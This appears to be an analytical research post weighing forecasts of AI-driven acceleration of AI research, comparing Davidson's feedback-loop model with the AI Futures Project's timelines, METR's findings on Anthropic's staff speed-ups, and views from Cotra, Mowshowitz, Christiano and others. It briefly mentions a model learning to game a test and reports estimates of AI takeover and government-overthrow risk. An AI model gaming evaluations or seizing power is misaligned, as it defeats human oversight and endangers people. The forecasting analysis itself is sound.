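The case for shorter timelines also holds even if Anthropic's staff exaggerated a good deal in their reports. In the August forecast, Lifland and colleagues defined the gain from AI as the speed-up minus 1, measured how quickly it was doubling, and extended that trend to the level that full automation of coding would require. The same calculation works for research as a whole. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of about 4 in March and 12 in October, so the gain rose from 3 to 11, doubling about every 3.7 months. If we assume, for illustration, that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 100, the trend reaches it about 12 months after October.

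If staff overstated both figures by a factor of about 2.6, as Redwood Research's guess for March would imply, the gain rose from about 0.55 to 3.65. This corrected gain has further to go but has been doubling faster, about every 2.6 months, so the target is still about 12 months away. With a target of 1,000, both versions give roughly two years. A constant exaggeration therefore hardly changes the date, but the date would change a great deal if the gain levelled off. The surveys are too informal to support a forecast on their own.

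An explosion requires the loop to work under conditions nobody has observed, and Anthropic's figures show how far the present loop is from them. Reported labour tripled between March and October, or about 1.6 doublings. If software was improving 2.5 times as fast as the old rate of four doublings a year, it doubled nearly six times over those seven months. That puts *a* at about 0.27. With Forethought's median values for the other two stages, the product is about 0.33. If software improved more slowly during 2026, as dprkay suspects, the product could be closer to 0.45. Both figures are above the range Naam's estimate implies but far below 1.

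A product this low is consistent with Davidson's argument. People still do part of every project, which limits how much labour better AI can add, and full automation would remove that limit. For progress to accelerate with the other values unchanged, *a* would have to rise to at least 0.83. Forethought's value of 1 is a reasonable assumption for fully automated research, but METR observed a company where people and AI work together. If labour responds strongly to capability before full automation, it is more likely to do so afterwards, but METR's findings don't measure that later response.

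This gap may explain why Davidson can call stage one "much stronger" and still make only a moderate update. Doubling stage one's expected strength after full automation, with the other stages unchanged, would raise Forethought's median r_cog from 1.2 to 2.4 and the chance of acceleration from 58% to about 90%. Davidson's view that acceleration could still go either way fits poorly with 90%. Either he expects stage one to lose much of its present strength once people no longer do any of the work, or he thinks the other stages will weaken. Raising the chance of acceleration to 75% would need a median r_cog of only about 1.7.

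The values for the other stages also have to stay high enough as labour increases much further. Anthropic's researchers may now have ten times the labour they would have without AI, while Forethought's definition of full automation begins with a 900-fold increase. Even if a reached 1, a fall in s (labour to effort) from 0.5 to 0.4 would bring the product down to 0.96, and progress would slowly fade. A similar fall in the returns to research would do the same. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, which is some reassurance about the period before full automation, but the larger increases in labour would come afterwards.

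Better evidence would come from watching how research labour responds as people's share of the work shrinks. At ten software doublings a year, if a is 0.83, research labour grows about 300-fold a year, or triples every ten weeks. The staff reports imply that it took seven months to triple in 2026.

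## How other forecasters read the same report

Davidson writes that he feels less bullish than the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters responded to METR on 10 November, two days before the first version of his post. Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is slightly easier to reach than full automation of AI research, because people might still add something to the system's work. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

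In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI a great deal, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The METR report influenced them more than any other source. They infer from it that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in their AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

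These figures also imply a view about what happens after automation. A forecaster who gave SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance, for example, would expect TED-AI to follow by the end of the year in about 64% of the futures where SAR arrives (0.35 / 0.55). With chances of 80% and 65%, the figure is 81%. Both figures would be higher without the December deadline, since SAR might arrive too late for TED-AI to follow by then. The group therefore seems more confident than Davidson about what comes after automation, though its most cautious members may not be far from him.

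### Extrapolations to a superhuman AI researcher

The simplest of the group's methods extrapolates research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Taste is measured in standard deviations (SD), based on how much human researchers differ. The LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) notes in *AI Takeoff* that AI in the AI Futures Model gains 3 SD of taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At twice that pace, it gains 3 SD in six months. Only about one researcher in 740 is 3 SD above average, so at this faster pace, AI with average taste would match the best researcher at a large company six months later. The group's extrapolation starts from somewhat below-average taste.

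| What the group extrapolates | SAR arrives | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, or the trend may steepen |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
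| AI's help per point on the capability index, if staff reports are accurate | December 2027 | The help from each point keeps growing |
| The same, if AI did almost nothing a year ago | July 2027 | The help from each point keeps growing |

The last two rows assume that the amount by which each index point multiplies AI's help will keep growing as it has recently. For example, if one ten-point rise multiplied the help by 1.5 and the next by 2, the one after would multiply it by 2.5 (these numbers are invented). Assuming that AI did almost nothing a year ago gives an earlier date, because it means the help appeared in a shorter time. Most of these dates depend on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

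Before METR published its report, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected to readings of the Anthropic chart behind the third row. He argues that handing more tasks to AI doesn't imply faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He points out that AI writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and release new features only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. METR found that Anthropic's models did improve faster as AI took on more of the research, which answers part of his objection. But the findings don't show that people's remaining share of the work will shrink to almost nothing, which a forecast of SAR in late 2027 requires.

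### The filtered model

The AI Futures Model simulates a company's progress as AI automates first coding and then research taste. The forecasters are unsure about many of its inputs, such as how much training compute and algorithmic efficiency AI needs before it can automate coding, so each run of the model uses different values. For the November update, they kept their old ranges for these inputs but discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7x speed-up from AI in November 2026 that they inferred from METR's report.

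In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. This is earlier than the simple extrapolation of research taste because these runs include the further speed-up from automation and usually start with better taste, typically that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than is usual in the remaining runs. The true figure for May may have been higher. Kwa's estimate of the help from coding agents implies about 1.4 for the spring, which would make the date later still.

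Filtering works less well when the evidence is this surprising. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, fewer than one run in 25 had reached 1.7 by November, and those runs did so because they used unusual input values. If Anthropic sped up partly because it expanded experiment compute faster than the model projects, the surviving runs match November for the wrong reason and are a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model got wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

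### Davidson's toy model

The group's list of simple methods includes a deliberately simplified "toy" model by Davidson. If a software intelligence explosion occurs, the model gives superintelligence in about a year, and the group infers that SAR would arrive sometime in 2027. This is consistent with Davidson's description of himself as less bullish, because his doubts are about whether such an explosion will occur.

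Superintelligence may be decades away if progress fades, but if progress keeps accelerating, even a long series of steps toward it takes little time. Forecasters who assume an intelligence explosion therefore rule out most of the futures in which superintelligence comes late.

Someone who thinks an explosion is 70% likely, and that "about a year" is the median date if it happens, should give superintelligence within a year only about a 35% chance by this route. If the feedback loop is strong enough for an explosion, AI probably also helps more with research before full automation, which makes the inferred date for SAR earlier. The toy model's date assumes an explosion, so it is not comparable with the unconditional dates in the table.

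Davidson has since moved slightly closer to the group's view. In his newsletter post on METR's report, he wrote that its findings did not address the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs. Eight days later, he concluded that this would probably not slow an explosion significantly. He hasn't withdrawn his other main doubt, that a shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress later.

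### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra had reached a similar date by 6 November. She writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that better AI speeds researchers up more and more. If they now do in a month what used to take a year, they will soon need less than a month. She considers this a reasonable default expectation.

Whether it leads to superintelligence so soon depends on how fast the help grows. Under the formula in her labour calculation, research labour must quadruple for the pace of algorithmic progress to double again, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up that tripled in the seven months to October. At that rate, labour would quadruple in about nine months. If algorithms now improve 3 times as fast as they used to and supply half of all progress, the next twelve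 months would bring roughly as much progress as three years at the old pace.

That would be an extraordinary year, but it might not be enough for superintelligence. For Cotra's date to be right, either three years of ordinary progress must be enough, or AI's help must grow faster than it did in 2026. Lifland and colleagues see reasons to expect faster growth, and think an exponential trend in the staff's speed-ups may be too conservative. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress.

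### Mowshowitz, Christiano and Patel

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed AI down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in when things happen.

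He also thinks the METR report contained little new. Anthropic and OpenAI had long been describing their internal pace of development, and he asks why anyone needed METR's investigators to confirm it. Mowshowitz had written earlier that neither of METR's main conclusions surprised him. The complaint is fair when aimed at people who had ignored the companies' statements, but an outside check still has some value when the companies have an interest in how fast they appear to be moving.

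Mowshowitz is more cautious than the AI Futures Project about when SAR will arrive, but he has little doubt about what happens next, which Davidson finds uncertain. He writes that a company with SAR can use it to build better AI and will quickly end up with TED-AI or superintelligence. His numbers therefore don't fit between Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's on a single scale from sceptical to bullish.

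Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his forecasts in three lectures and an interview. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his main forecast as a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he puts the chance of AI actually taking over at about 10%. If both figures cover roughly the same period and assume no slowdown, they imply about a 30% chance that such an AI takes over once it exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he also sees a 50% chance of disaster, not limited to the next year, if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

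Christiano's 1 in 3 is the figure closest to Davidson's question, but it combines two chances that Davidson treats separately, the chance that automation comes soon enough and the chance that an explosion then follows quickly. Chances of 55% and 60% would produce 1 in 3, and so would 40% and 83%. Christiano could therefore agree with Davidson about the feedback loop and still arrive at 1 in 3.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He cites the METR report and AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers. He expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards.

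Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a later conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, though he may have meant the whole economy and not AI research alone. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

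### Sceptics of the report

Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it after further thought and new evidence. Some of his doubts concern the 12-fold productivity figure from Anthropic's staff. He suggests that people might say they are 12 times as productive, but bets that they would not say they are 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. He wrote his explainer in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a speed-up of about 5. But that was one burst of suitable work, and he doesn't think the speed-up applies to the rest of what he does.

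If the wording inflated the answers, it probably did so in every month of polling, so the level of the speed-up is more doubtful than its growth. If staff tend to think of their best days when they answer, the reported trend would be too steep, because the best days improve faster than the average as AI gets better at some kinds of work. The group's mid-2028 forecast, which is based on staff reports, would then be too early.

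Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people's updates have been so asymmetric. Some readers posted that the METR report made them feel physically ill. OpenAI published less dramatic figures about two weeks later, and anyone who changed their views a lot because of one company's data should have at least partly reversed that change after seeing another's. Naam uses his own analysis of OpenAI's and Google's data to challenge the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

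### Compounding, research judgement and compute

Much of the disagreement about compounding depends on when AI's help became large. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months. If the speed-up was already 1.4 in May, the gain doubled only about every seven months, and Cotra's extrapolation looks much too fast. Anthropic's records could probably narrow this down, since the company has been measuring its own speed-up for some time.

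Forecasters also disagree about research judgement, which matters a lot in ronbodkin's version of the AI Futures Model. He splits this judgement, or "research taste", into two skills. Researchers usually test an idea in a small experiment first, and "transfer" is the share of the gain that survives in a large one. "Validity" is how far a better score means a model that is more useful in practice. A company can check transfer by running the large experiment, so AI can learn it by trial and error. Validity is much harder to check, because a model may have learned to game the test and its real value may only appear when people use it.

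In the AI Futures Model, taste as a whole improves by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin treats transfer and validity as separate skills, keeping that rate for transfer but lowering it to 0.5 SD for validity. This change moves the model's date for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Nobody has measured the 0.5, so the later date shows how sensitive the forecast is to this input but isn't strong evidence for 2029.

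Although one skill improves six times more slowly, the wait from November 2026 grows only about fourfold, from 7 months to 27. One reason is that ronbodkin ties validity to progress rather than to calendar time. A gain of 2 SD takes four years at the 2025 pace of progress, but two years if progress is twice as fast. In this model, even AI with poor judgement speeds up progress, so its judgement improves sooner.

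That assumption may be too generous. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Faster research inside a company wouldn't make those data arrive much sooner. If validity improved by 0.5 SD per calendar year, a gain of 2 SD would take four years however fast the rest of research went. Tadepalli similarly questions whether SAR leads quickly to TED-AI. Davidson's three stages don't separate this problem from the others, but it would appear as a weaker first stage, with higher scores producing a smaller increase in useful research labour.

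Davidson and the AI Futures Project differ partly because they ask different questions about compute. Davidson holds hardware fixed, while the AI Futures Model lets compute keep growing along a preset projection, as does ronbodkin's variant, at about 180% a year. A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on fixed hardware can still greatly amplify the progress that new hardware brings. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right to expect TED-AI soon after SAR even if Davidson's software intelligence explosion never happens.

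They may also disagree about how much a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress. Suppose it caps algorithmic progress at 10 times its pace before AI began to help, which is one reading of the moderate view that Davidson finds plausible. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress could reach 5.5 times the old pace. A year at that rate might well be enough to get from SAR to TED-AI. But progress would have stopped accelerating by then, and anything that needed another twenty years of progress at the old pace would still be more than three and a half years away.
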